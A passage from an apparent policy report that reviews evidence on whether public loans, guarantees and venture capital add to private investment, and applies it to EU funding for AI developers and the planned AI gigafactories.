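These institutions were studying their own programmes. Sinnott and colleagues work in the EIB's economics department. Debora Revoltella, who heads that department, co-wrote *EIB Group support for EU businesses* (Fratto and Revoltella, 2024), a summary of the group's impact studies. Bertoni and colleagues are university professors, but the European Investment Fund supplied their data and published their reports. The lender knows who borrowed, when and on what terms, so its economists can do studies that outsiders usually cannot,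 but it also decides which programmes to study. There is no sign that anyone distorted the results, and the European Investment Fund published the unwelcome finding on productivity. The studies would still be more convincing if outside researchers could repeat them with the same loan records.

Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020) compiles 1,066 estimates from 50 Italian studies. About 32% were significantly positive, 6% were significantly negative, and the rest were statistically unclear. Among estimates that combined matching with difference-in-differences, only 25% were significantly positive. Small samples can produce unclear estimates even when a programme works, whereas the EIB Group's samples are large enough to detect modest effects. In 2025, the European Central Bank described a more favourable study,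 in which firms with money from the EU's structural and investment funds increased their capital stock by 15% and financially constrained firms responded more.

### State aid to large listed companies

The study with the largest companies had the least favourable result. *A Bitter Aftertaste* (Brandao Marques and Toprak, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers state aid to listed companies in six EU countries and the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2023. The average company in the data had about 10,000 employees and revenue of €2.4 billion. The aid came from national governments and was mostly grants, so it differs from an EFSI guarantee.

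Brandao Marques and Toprak used share prices instead of matching firms. They measured how far a company's share price moved compared with the market on the day a government granted it aid. Investors should already have priced in any aid they expected, so the movement should reflect only the surprise. A government may choose companies because it expects them to grow, or to fail, but investors know about those prospects too. The size of the surprise should therefore be unrelated to a company's prospects, and the researchers could test whether companies with larger surprises did better afterwards.

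Unexpected aid worth 1% of a company's market value raised employment by about 0.3% and revenue by about 0.6% in the following year. By the study's rough conversion, €100 million of unexpected aid led the average company to add 30 employees and €15 million of annual revenue. The study found no significant effect on investment or productivity, and the results were similar for grants and loans. The gain in employment was close to 1% for the smallest companies in the sample, while the largest showed no significant gain. Companies with less cash coming in relative to their debts also responded more.

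The estimated effect on investment was positive, at about 0.44% for each 1% surprise, but the true effect could be zero or above 1%. The study measured investment by the growth of total assets, which include cash and inventories as well as factories. Share prices also move for other reasons on the day aid arrives. Price movements one week earlier predicted nothing, which suggests that the method does pick up the aid. But the overall effect was no longer significant when the study allowed for a different effect during the pandemic.

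Brandao Marques and Toprak also found that companies without aid lost employment, revenue and productivity when governments in other countries aided companies in the same industry. After one year the harm was at least half as large as the recipients' gain, and after two years it outweighed the gain. The harm was greater in industries with few competitors. Competitors' investment also fell when the sample included unlisted firms. The researchers recommend allocating aid competitively at EU level instead of country by country. This gives some support to EU-wide vehicles like EFSI, although the study did not test aid from the EU.

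Their investment result does not contradict Frayman's. The EIB lends for specific projects, so its borrowers have to build something, whereas a company with a grant may have no such obligation. But requiring a project also creates the timing problem described above, because it selects companies that are about to invest.

### Rivals, selection and private lenders

Displacement can appear as growth in a matched comparison. Suppose two printing firms would each have added €30,000 of equipment. One receives a public loan and takes some of the other's customers, so it adds €40,000 and its rival adds €20,000. Difference-in-differences estimates the loan's effect at €20,000, although the two firms together bought as much equipment as they would have without it. In samples of many thousands of firms, few matched pairs will be direct rivals, so this error may be small. But the estimate leaves out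 the harm to all the other rivals.

Selection may also explain part of the survival gap. By the end of 2024, 19% of the matched firms in the COSME study had failed or dissolved, compared with 12% of the guaranteed firms. Much of the gap had appeared by the end of the second year after the loan. The loans may have kept firms alive, but a bank learns things about a borrower that the borrower's accounts do not show. It will avoid firms that seem close to failure, even when a guarantee would cover part of the loss.

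Researchers can reduce this problem when support stops for reasons unrelated to the firms. *EXIM Exit* uses the partial shutdown of the US Export-Import Bank, which finances exports, between 2015 and 2019. The bank's charter lapsed, and its board then had too few members to make decisions. Exporters' prospects did not cause the shutdown, so it provides a cleaner test than a comparison that depends on which firms chose to apply. EFSI had no similar interruption, but a fund could create a comparable test with a rule such as a cut-off score for support.

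Company accounts also contain little information about who else put in money. If a firm borrows €1 million with public support and its assets grow by €1 million, private lenders may have added nothing. Sinnott and colleagues found that the ratio of debt to assets rose by about two percentage points after an EIB-backed loan, so borrowers did not simply use the new loan to pay off old ones. This is evidence against complete crowding out, but it does not show that the public loan attracted any private lender, which is the central claim made for leveraged funds.

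### What carries over to large technology companies

The pattern most likely to carry over to AI companies is that support does more for firms that have trouble raising money. Researchers using different methods found this among small firms in Belgium, France and Italy, among the EIB's borrowers across the EU, where mid-caps gained least, and among the listed companies in the IMF study. A young AI company with few assets to pledge and a short record resembles the firms that gained most, while a technology company that can easily sell bonds or shares resembles the large listed companies, for which the employment gain disappeared. Frayman's finding is the main reason not to assume that large companies never respond, but an EIB loan toward a company's existing project differs from an offer to a developer that already has more investors than it needs.

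The size of these effects cannot be applied to frontier AI developers. Bertoni and colleagues excluded firms with more than about €42 million in assets, so an increase of 24.7 points in a small firm's machinery does not predict a frontier developer's spending. Fixed assets are also a poor measure for a developer that rents its computing power, because rent usually appears as a running cost. A company that builds its own data centres would show enormous growth in fixed assets with or without public support. There are only a handful of frontier developers, all expanding quickly and in different ways, so a researcher could not find matched firms that credibly represent what one of them would have done without the fund.

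Harm to competitors could matter more in AI than in most industries. If chips are scarce, a loan that helps one developer buy more of them leaves fewer for the others, and the IMF study found the greatest harm where there were few competitors. This harm is a loss for a fund meant to raise total investment, but taking business from less accountable rivals could be part of the purpose of a fund meant to steer money toward safer developers. The IMF estimates suggest that aid can move revenue and employment between companies, though only by small amounts and mostly when the recipient is short of money.

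## Whether public venture capital adds to private venture capital

Young AI developers raise most of their money by selling shares, so the evidence on loans and guarantees covers only part of the question. These companies have few assets to pledge and often no steady revenue to pay interest from, and lenders gain little when a borrower does extremely well. Suppose an investor puts €1 million into each of ten start-ups and six fail. A lender would need 150% interest from the four survivors to break even. A shareholder could lose everything on nine and still collect €20 million if the tenth rose twentyfold in value.

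Venture capital funds specialise in investments of this kind. Their managers choose the companies, while outside investors such as pension funds and wealthy individuals supply most of the money. Governments are already large suppliers. *Governmental Venture Capital Policies are not all alike*, which draws on the annual reports of 128 public agencies, found that governments provided 30.9% of the venture capital invested in 11 European countries between 2007 and 2021. *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) counted 755 government programmes for new companies worldwide and estimated that their funding was at least half as large as private venture capital.

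### How a fund of funds can add money or replace it

A public fund of funds, such as the EIF under EFSI, commits part of a venture fund's money, and the venture fund's manager raises the rest from private investors and picks the companies. The OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*, which compares nine countries, describes a general shift toward such indirect investment and toward later-stage companies.

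A public commitment can bring private money into a venture fund or displace it. For example, two funds might each want to raise €100 million. The first has promises of €50 million from private investors, who will withdraw unless the fund reaches €80 million. A public commitment of €30 million lets it go ahead, and so draws in €50 million that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The second already has private offers for the full €100 million. Its manager accepts €30 million from the public body, perhaps for prestige or in the hope of a long relationship, and turns away €30 million of private money.

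The first fund reports €1.67 of private money for each public euro and the second reports €2.33. By the usual measure, the public body did better in the second fund, even though that fund did not need public money.

Governments often try to avoid bad choices by investing only alongside private investors, who have a reason to examine a company carefully because they risk their own money. But this matching rule also ties public money to private preferences. According to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs* (2026), public programmes are often neutral between sectors and tend to follow market trends, partly because private investors almost always match the public money. Some governments have recently begun to target sectors such as green technology and defence. An AI fund with a matching rule could not invest in a developer that private investors had rejected, however careful that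 developer was about safety.

### When public support displaces private funds

The best-known case of public support displacing private venture capital is in Canada, where governments gave tax credits to individuals who bought shares in venture funds sponsored by trade unions. Cumming and MacIntosh (2006), in *Crowding out private equity*, argued that these funds would be less profitable than private ones because their managers had weaker incentives to serve investors. Using data up to 2001, they found evidence that the funds had nevertheless crowded out private venture capital.

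A tax credit can let a weaker fund outbid a stronger one for deals. If the credit returns 30% of the purchase price, an investor who puts in C$100 pays C$70 after the credit and breaks even if the fund loses 30% of its value. The fund can therefore pay almost C$143 for shares worth C$100 without its investors losing money. Private funds that keep losing deals at these prices will find it harder to raise money, and if they shrink by more than the subsidised funds grow, companies end up with less capital in total.

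The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost of the credits at about C$300 million in 2006 in *The Failure of Labour Sponsored Funds* and suggested that the total supply of venture capital may have fallen. In a 2016 post for Oxford Law Blogs, researchers repeated the earlier analysis with data up to 2011 and got very similar results. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, also found signs of crowding out in Canada, along with weaker help for the companies, but considered their data too limited to settle whether the programmes did more harm than good.

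A fund that invests on the same terms as private investors would not have the advantage that the tax credits gave. Canada has since moved in this direction. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the government had put C$1.2 billion into funds of funds run by private managers, and that the venture funds they supported had invested C$5.2 billion in Canadian companies by December 2023. A study of the programmes credited them with crowding in private capital. But either of the two €100 million funds described above could produce a ratio of total investment to public money of more than four to one.

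### Companies with both kinds of investor

Studies that cover many countries are more favourable. *Public versus private venture capital* (Leleux and Surlemont, 2003) compared European countries, allowing for differences in their legal systems, and found that public money complemented private money. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies with both public and private backers raised more than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only public ones. Countries and sectors with more public venture capital also had more venture-backed companies and more money per company, which the paper took as a sign that public money "largely augments rather than displaces" private money.

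Both patterns have other possible explanations. A company that raises a large round needs more investors, so it is more likely to include a public one, and the size of the round may therefore explain the mixed backing rather than result from it. Governments may also expand their programmes where venture capital is already growing. In the 2010 version of the paper, Brander, Du and Hellmann used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of public money from the qualities of the companies that received it, and concluded that hidden differences between companies could not account for their results on performance.

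Those results depended on how much public money a company had. Companies with a modest share of public money did better than those with none, but companies that relied on it heavily did worse, according to *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2011), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The sample covered 21,852 companies in 25 countries that received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. A company counted as successful if its investors could sell their shares through a stock market listing or a takeover.

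The poor results came mainly from periods when private venture capital was abundant, and the good results came only from funds that governments supported but did not own outright. Both findings matter for AI, where private investors have been eager and may already have taken the best companies before a public fund can invest.

Berger, Dechezleprêtre and Fadic (2024) found in *What is the role of Government Venture Capital for innovation-driven entrepreneurship?* that government-backed companies were generally riskier, raised less follow-on funding and produced less innovation than privately backed ones. The gaps were much smaller when private investors also took part. This could mean that private investors improve the companies, or only that they avoid the weakest.

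Researchers also disagree about method. Cumming and Johan (2019), in *Government venture capital research*, criticized some studies for using measures that ranked Austria and Hungary among the world's best venture capital markets and the United Kingdom last. They argued that such errors had led to policy advice opposite to what the data supported.

### Do private investors follow public ones?

If a public fund's approval reassures private investors, they should invest more in later rounds. *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (Andonov, Li and Smeets, 2025) tests this on 344 government-backed institutions, including the EIF and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. These institutions took part in 17% of the world's venture capital deals between 1995 and 2021, mostly through funds.

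In developed countries, companies backed by public institutions were as likely as others to raise another round, but more of the new money came from other public institutions and less from conventional investors. Managers of publicly backed funds also raised about 0.2 fewer successor funds each, even after Andonov and colleagues controlled for the first fund's returns.

The public institutions also did not take the risks that private investors avoided. They were about three percentage points less likely than conventional investors to back companies at the earliest stage. In developed countries, they were about two points less likely to back high-technology companies, a category that includes AI. Institutions that belonged to banks, as the EIF does, were especially reluctant to support first-time funds and new managers.

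Andonov and colleagues warn against reading all of this as cause and effect. Public institutions may have backed managers who were already losing favour with private investors. But the companies do not appear to have been weaker, since they grew about as fast as similar privately backed companies before and after the investment.

Public institutions that bought shares in companies directly chose more early-stage and high-technology companies, and those companies attracted more follow-on money from commercial investors. However, few public institutions have the staff to choose companies well. Taking a larger stake in a venture fund was associated with fewer successful sales and less follow-on money, so it was not a substitute for investing directly.

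The evidence from China on private investors is more encouraging. By 2023 Chinese governments had set up more than 1,800 "guidance funds", which invest public money alongside private money in favoured industries, with a combined fundraising goal of $1.52 trillion. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) uses a 2014 change in the budget law to study the funds' effect. The change made it harder for cities to borrow and to subsidise companies, and many of the cities that had relied most on subsidies turned to venture capital instead.

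After the reform, the number of public venture investments in a city rose by 0.38%, and the number of private ones by 0.35%, for every 1% by which its earlier subsidies had been higher. Neither kind had diverged this way between cities before 2014. Private investors responded more where local governments had regularly invested jointly with them and where private capital was already plentiful. A history of joint investment mattered more for young companies, and plentiful private capital for older ones.

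However, the reform increased public venture capital and cut subsidies at the same time, so private investors may have been reacting partly to the cuts. Cheng and colleagues also measured the number of investments, not their value, so they could not show how much private money each public yuan attracted.

Public money in China also seems to have changed which companies people start. The same reform reduced the number of new firms, although those that did open had more capital. A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), also found more early-stage investment but fewer start-ups. The explanation given there is that capital flooded into the sectors the government favoured and left entrepreneurs in other sectors short of money. This is some of the best evidence that public equity can steer private capital between industries, and that other industries can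 lose out as a result. But Chinese officials also control land, permits and public contracts, so an investor who follows them into a sector may be counting on those as well as on public money.

Officials can also direct investment badly. According to *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, private investors want profits, the central government has geopolitical aims, and local leaders want promotion. The paper also describes these investments as harder to supervise than older kinds of industrial policy because of their technical complexity.

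Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that Chinese government funds chose AI companies that looked weaker beforehand than those private funds chose, but that then grew faster. Private funds tended to invest after government funds, especially when a company looked weak and its home town's government had invested in it directly. Among AI companies with both kinds of investor, 71% had received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief on the paper.

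If the order were random, the figure would be about 50%, so 71% is a real but moderate difference. The figure excludes companies that received government money but never attracted a private investor. It is also unclear, according to the brief, whether the resulting innovation was worth the cost. Still, this is the closest test so far of whether public equity can lead private investors to AI companies they had overlooked. Investors overlooked these companies because they lacked information about them, a problem that a well-known developer does not have.

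### Where EFSI's equity money went

EFSI's main equity products for small firms had the highest multiplier in the fund. The European Court of Auditors listed it as 36.56, compared with 16.08 for EFSI as a whole. Each euro of public contribution supported €2.33 of EIF investment, and the EIF counted €15.70 of total investment for each euro it invested.

The second ratio includes the EIF's standard factor of 2.5, and dividing 15.70 by 2.5 suggests that the average fund was about 6.3 times as large as the EIF's stake in it. A public investor can therefore raise its multiplier by taking small stakes in large funds, which usually need public money least.

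Almost all the fund managers who answered the auditors' questionnaire said that working with the EIF had improved their operations and given them useful knowledge. This non-financial help may have made the funds better without making them larger.

By the end of 2022, the supported funds had invested €15.7 billion in companies. About 16% of it went outside the EU, and almost half of that went to the United States.

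| Location of the companies | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU (including the UK under contracts signed before Brexit) | 13,144 | 83.8% |
| United States | 1,187 | 7.6% |
| United Kingdom, under contracts signed after Brexit | 615 | 3.9% |
| Switzerland | 260 | 1.7% |
| Israel | 216 | 1.4% |
| Other countries outside the EU | 271 | 1.7% |

The United States received more than any EU country except France, Italy, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. This was legal because the rules let up to half of each equity product go outside the EU. The EIB Group left these investments out of its total for investment mobilised. Some of the American companies may have European founders or staff, but the figures do not record this.

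Managers put 84% of the money into the EU, far above the required minimum of at most half, so the location rule probably changed few decisions. A stricter rule might not change many either. Suppose a €100 million venture fund has €25 million of public money and must invest €50 million in Europe. If its manager already planned to invest €80 million there, the obligation has no effect. If the manager planned only €40 million, the obligation moves €10 million to Europe, but the fund's private investors can offset that by putting more of their other money into American funds.

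The public also had no easy way to see where the money went. The EIB Group labelled 75% of its signed small-firm equity "multi-country", and neither its reports nor the official evaluations gave the amount invested outside the EU. The auditors recommended that future programmes report the countries and the total invested outside the EU. A company's location is easier to check than the quality of its safety testing, so a fund that wanted to steer money toward safer AI developers would need much better reporting than EFSI had.

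### Public stakes in AI developers

Several public investors own shares in AI developers, but private investors led the largest funding rounds they joined. Mistral AI's first round raised €105 million in June 2023. The American venture firm Lightspeed led it, Bpifrance took part, and the European Investment Fund (EIF) helped finance it through the venture firm Headline. Public support could have mattered because Mistral was weeks old and had no product, but the round had several private investors and would probably have closed without public money.

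The evidence that public money added to private investment is even weaker for Mistral's September 2025 round. The round raised €1.7 billion, of which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion. Bpifrance and other investors, including Nvidia and the American firm Andreessen Horowitz, supplied the remaining €400 million. Mistral did not publish each investor's amount, but Bpifrance's part must have been less than a quarter of the total, and the other investors could easily have covered it. The French state may have wanted a stake for other reasons, such as a share of the profits or a French shareholder in a company it considers strategic.

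State-owned investment funds also hold shares in the largest American developers. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion round that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised in September 2025. Private firms led that round too. Funds like these invest mainly for profit, so they are unlikely to finance what private investors would not.

Newer public vehicles are small compared with such rounds. The British government promised up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI unit, about a third of what Mistral raised in one round. Spread over dozens of young companies, that money could decide whether some of them survive their first years. The EU's Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to make larger investments in larger companies, again alongside private investors. It will therefore operate where private money is easiest to find, and where its managers will find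 it hardest to show that a company would not have raised the money without them.

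## Whether AI developers are short of capital

A public fund can add to investment only where worthwhile projects cannot get finance on workable terms, a shortfall economists call a financing gap. When the Commission proposed EFSI in 2014, investment had slumped across the EU. AI investment, by contrast, is booming, so any gap must lie in particular parts of the industry.

### How much private companies are spending

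Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh reports that projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. He estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and that the American buildout will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of US national income a year, a larger share than the railways or the highways took when they were built.

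A fund the size of EFSI would be small beside the five companies' projected spending for 2026. The EIB Group financing that EFSI's planners expected, about €100 billion, equals about seven weeks of that spending at the July 2026 exchange rate.

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so a large part of their spending is under long contracts. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

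The figure counts what Anthropic has promised to pay, so it does not show that Anthropic has the money. To meet these commitments, it will have to grow very quickly or keep raising capital. But suppliers would be unlikely to sign contracts this large with a customer they expected to run out of funds.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently the five companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated. In 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, their capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures, private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and bonds backed by future rents.

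In a common arrangement, a separate company owns the data centre. Infrastructure and private equity funds buy its shares, and banks or credit funds lend it the rest of the money it needs. Suppose the building and power supply of a 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion, which is about what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates. If Microsoft signs a 15-year lease at $300 million a year, it will owe the company $4.5 billion in rent. Microsoft is one of the world's most reliable debtors, so the lenders do not need to know whether a particular AI model will succeed.

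Frontier developers also benefit, because they use data centres that others have financed by relying on a cloud company's credit. The lease gives lenders much of the reassurance that EFSI's guarantee gave them. A public guarantor would therefore offer protection that a private company already supplies, and lenders might simply replace the private protection with the public one.

The move to outside finance could still be an early sign of strain. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these structures add debt to the data centres while leaving the cloud companies' accounts looking healthy, and that lenders depend on a handful of tenants and on chips that age quickly. If lenders lost confidence, a financing gap could open within months, and a guarantee offered then would be much more likely to lead to investment that would not otherwise happen. It would also leave taxpayers with the risk that private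 lenders had just rejected.

### Limits that money does not remove

Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. A 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households, and its demand is almost continuous. It needs its own substations and high-voltage connections, which take time to build however much money the owner has.

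SpaceX has pledged more than $74 billion for two AI campuses, in Arizona and Texas. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* (Sean, 2026) lists a county permit, a power contract, and public votes at both sites on 9 December 2026 as steps that must come before either campus can earn anything. A public loan would not speed up any of these.

When inputs such as grid power are this scarce, extra finance can raise their price without adding much capacity. Suppose a region has 500 megawatts of spare grid capacity and two developers each want all of it. A guarantee from a public fund might let the second developer outbid the first, but the region would still get one campus. The fund would have changed who builds without increasing investment.

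Europe is also at a disadvantage on electricity, which can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing but not the cost of electricity.

### From InvestAI to the gigafactories

The EU's main answer is its plan for AI gigafactories, where companies would train and run advanced models. When the Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025, it set aside €20 billion of the €200 billion target for four or five of them. By June 2025, 76 respondents had proposed 60 sites in 16 member states (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies were together ready to invest more than €230 billion,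 but that not every proposal would go ahead (Newswav, *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*).

The €230 billion was the total in companies' expressions of interest, which did not commit them to invest. If they had been ready to invest that much, a few billion of public money would have been unnecessary. The number of serious candidates soon fell, and by June 2026 The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* put the expected number of bidders at only about ten.

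The form of support changed too. In draft slides, EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment. Under its later official answers to questions, each bidder could have chosen to receive either money up front or a promise to buy computing time. The call that opened on 30 July 2026 offered only the promise.

The Commission agreed with the EIB that the bank would advise bidders and perhaps lend to them (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). If the bank lends, the gigafactories would have both guaranteed sales and the kind of public loan that EFSI supported.

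The European Commission's call is for up to seven AI gigafactories. The Commission hopes that €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from member states, will draw €20 billion from private investors. SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion of data centre investment in France, which would be two and a half times the programme's €30 billion total.

### How the advance purchase works

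The companies that win a contract pay for the whole site. Once it is running, the EU and the participating states buy a share of its computing time at an agreed price for five years. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe the public buyers as a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large early customer whose contract helps the owner raise money from others. The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which includes chips, storage and networks but not the building. Member states must at least match the EU's payments.

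The call has separate competitions for four medium-sized and three large sites. Each site would open with part of its equipment and expand later. EuroHPC JU measures a site's size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Per site | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
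| EU payments for the first stage | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payments for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Equipment cost at which the 17% cap allows the full EU sum | €2.9 billion | €5.9 billion |

The last row is the maximum EU payment divided by 17%. A large site would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive its full €1 billion, but EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion, so some sites may receive less than the maximum.

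A guaranteed sale is worth less to a company than a grant of the same size, because the money arrives later. If public buyers pay €100 million in five equal annual instalments and the company's cost of capital is 8%, those payments are worth about €80 million on the day the site opens. EuroHPC JU promised in earlier answers to add an amount to cover this difference, but the tender caps the total purchase cost, which appears to leave little room for it.

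The guarantee also covers only part of the risk. If a medium site has €2.9 billion of equipment that lasts five years, it loses almost €600 million of value each year. The EU and the states would pay about €200 million a year. The owner has to recover the other €400 million, plus the cost of the building, staff and electricity, from commercial customers.

### How much of the money is firm

The call commits €1 billion under the EU's current budget, which ends in 2027, with €100 million for each of the four medium sites and €200 million for each of the three large ones. The other €4 billion depends on the next seven-year budget, the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU, and later spending decisions. The committed €1 billion covers sites with at least 220,000 chips in total, compared with 600,000 if all seven expand as planned.

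Governments were still negotiating the EU's next multiannual financial framework (MFF) when the call opened. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a senior Commission official as saying, "We cannot pre-empt the decisions about the next MFF," and attributes the two-stage design largely to this shortage of money. A bank deciding whether to lend in 2027 can count the €1 billion and the states' matching payments as future income, but it cannot safely count the rest.

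National money is also slow to arrive. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies usually submit large tenders close to the deadline, which was still three weeks away. On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

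The deadline for large sites passed on 3 December, and EuroHPC JU does not appear to have published the number of bids. Several groups had announced plans to take part. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Skeleton and Verda intended to bid for a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Portugal was offering up to €200 million towards a bid at Sines, with an equal sum from the EU (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

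Public contributions can be small relative to the projects. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. The Next Web described a French proposal costing €10 billion. If that project won a contract and the EU matched the French money, the two contributions would cover 2% of its cost. Payments for the expansion could raise that share, but 2% is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds the site.

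### A multiplier of three, six or fifteen

The gigafactory plan implies a multiplier of 3, which is €30 billion of total investment divided by €10 billion of public money. EFSI's planners promised 15, but much of the gap arises because they divided total investment only by the money that the EU and the EIB put at risk, leaving out national governments' contributions. The same method gives the gigafactories a multiplier of 6, which is €30 billion divided by the EU's €5 billion.

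The two kinds of public money also differ, because EFSI's €33.5 billion was mostly cover for possible losses, whereas the EU and the states will spend the gigafactory money in return for computing time. EFSI's external multiplier of 5, the total investment per euro of EIB Group financing, is a closer comparison, and the EU expects only a slightly higher ratio for the gigafactories.

The 17% cap allows a rough check on the €30 billion total. If €5 billion of EU money covers 17% of the cost of computing equipment, that equipment costs about €29 billion, which is almost the whole total without counting buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that equipment accounts for about two-thirds of a campus's cost. On that basis, seven sites large enough to draw all the EU money would cost about €43 billion, and the multiplier on all public money would be a little over 4.

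EFSI's higher multiplier is no reason to prefer its design, because public buyers who pay for a third of the equipment are more likely to affect the decision to build than a guarantor who covers a fifteenth of the cost.

### Who will fill the machines

Commission officials insist that the sites must cover their own costs by selling commercial services, because computing power for AI is scarce and valuable. But if it is so scarce, private investors should be willing to build more of it without public customers.

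Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that an AI developer may be short of customers rather than capital. The company is doubling the number of chips at its AI centre in Munich at a cost of almost €250 million, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* ("Sold out"). But its chief executive, Tim Höttges, says that the EU tender promises too little use of the machines, and that Telekom would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand. A company may be sure of selling 20 megawatts of computing in Munich but unsure of finding customers for 150 megawatts. In that case, an advance purchase would address the problem more directly than a loan.

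The largest available customers are American. Under the tender, bidders may sign up global cloud companies as anchor customers. Those companies may run their share of the site themselves, and the services they sell may be exempt from the rules meant to keep gigafactories under European control. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make such sites profitable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EAIF (2026), a European AI association, had asked the Commission in March to reserve capacity for European users and give priority to start-ups, small firms and research institutes.

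The Commission reasons that large cloud companies can fill a site in its first years, while European demand catches up. Bidders must present a timetable for widening their customer base, and the screening of users covers the whole site, including the part an American company rents. According to the Commission's impact assessment for a related law, which Open Future quotes, data centre operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster.

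The same finding weakens the case that public money produces investment that would not otherwise happen. Private lenders will finance a data centre that Microsoft has agreed to rent, so a gigafactory that signs such a tenant could probably have raised its money without the EU. A site that relies on universities and young European companies needs the public contract much more, but it is also more likely to have unused capacity. EuroHPC JU could get some evidence of this by asking each bidder how much of its financing depends on the public contract and how much on signed leases. Bidders would have a reason to exaggerate their dependence on the public contract.

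Some building is going ahead without public support. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, considered leading a German bid. The Next Web reported that the long and complex tender had cooled its interest, and that it was building a data centre south of Berlin without waiting for subsidies. Support for that project would have been deadweight, because the company was building it anyway.

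### Frontier developers

Public money is least likely to increase total investment when it goes to the largest developers. Their suppliers accept promises worth hundreds of billions of dollars, cloud companies back them with their own credit, and private investors have led even the funding rounds that state-owned funds joined. A loan guarantee might lower such a developer's interest bill, but it would probably not change how many chips the developer buys, which depends heavily on the availability of chips and power.

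A fund might instead look for a gap within a frontier developer, in work that investors do not reward. Protecting its models from theft, for example, benefits the public as well as the company, so the company may spend too little on it. If a fund lends €200 million for security to a developer that had already budgeted €150 million for it, at most €50 million of the project is additional, and the developer can spend the freed €150 million on more training. The accounts would show a €200 million security project, but the company might be no safer than if it had received a €50 million grant.

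AI developers could quickly become short of capital if revenue disappoints, because they have large fixed commitments. A developer that owes hundreds of billions for computing and cannot raise more capital would accept public money on almost any terms. But a government would need to prepare a fund in advance to use that opportunity well. It would also need to decide whether it wanted the investment to continue at all, since investors later regret some of the spending in a boom.

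### Smaller and European developers

A financing gap is more plausible for developers that have good prospects but no cloud company behind them. Banks that lend for data centres look at the tenant's credit. No one would lend against a ten-year lease signed by a two-year-old company with €30 million in cash, so such a company buys computing time in small amounts or pays a large deposit.

A first-loss guarantee could help here much as it did for small firms under EFSI. Suppose a start-up wants €20 million of computing time over three years, and the supplier asks for €10 million up front because it doubts the start-up will survive. If a public fund covers the first €8 million of the supplier's losses, the supplier might accept €2 million up front. That would leave the start-up €8 million to spend on staff. The loan studies likewise found larger effects among small, young firms.

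European developers are short of capital for training frontier models compared with what the leading American companies spend. The €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 would pay for about a quarter of a 200-megawatt campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates would cost $8.2 billion. Investors may think that these developers are unlikely to catch up, so the shortage does not prove a market failure.

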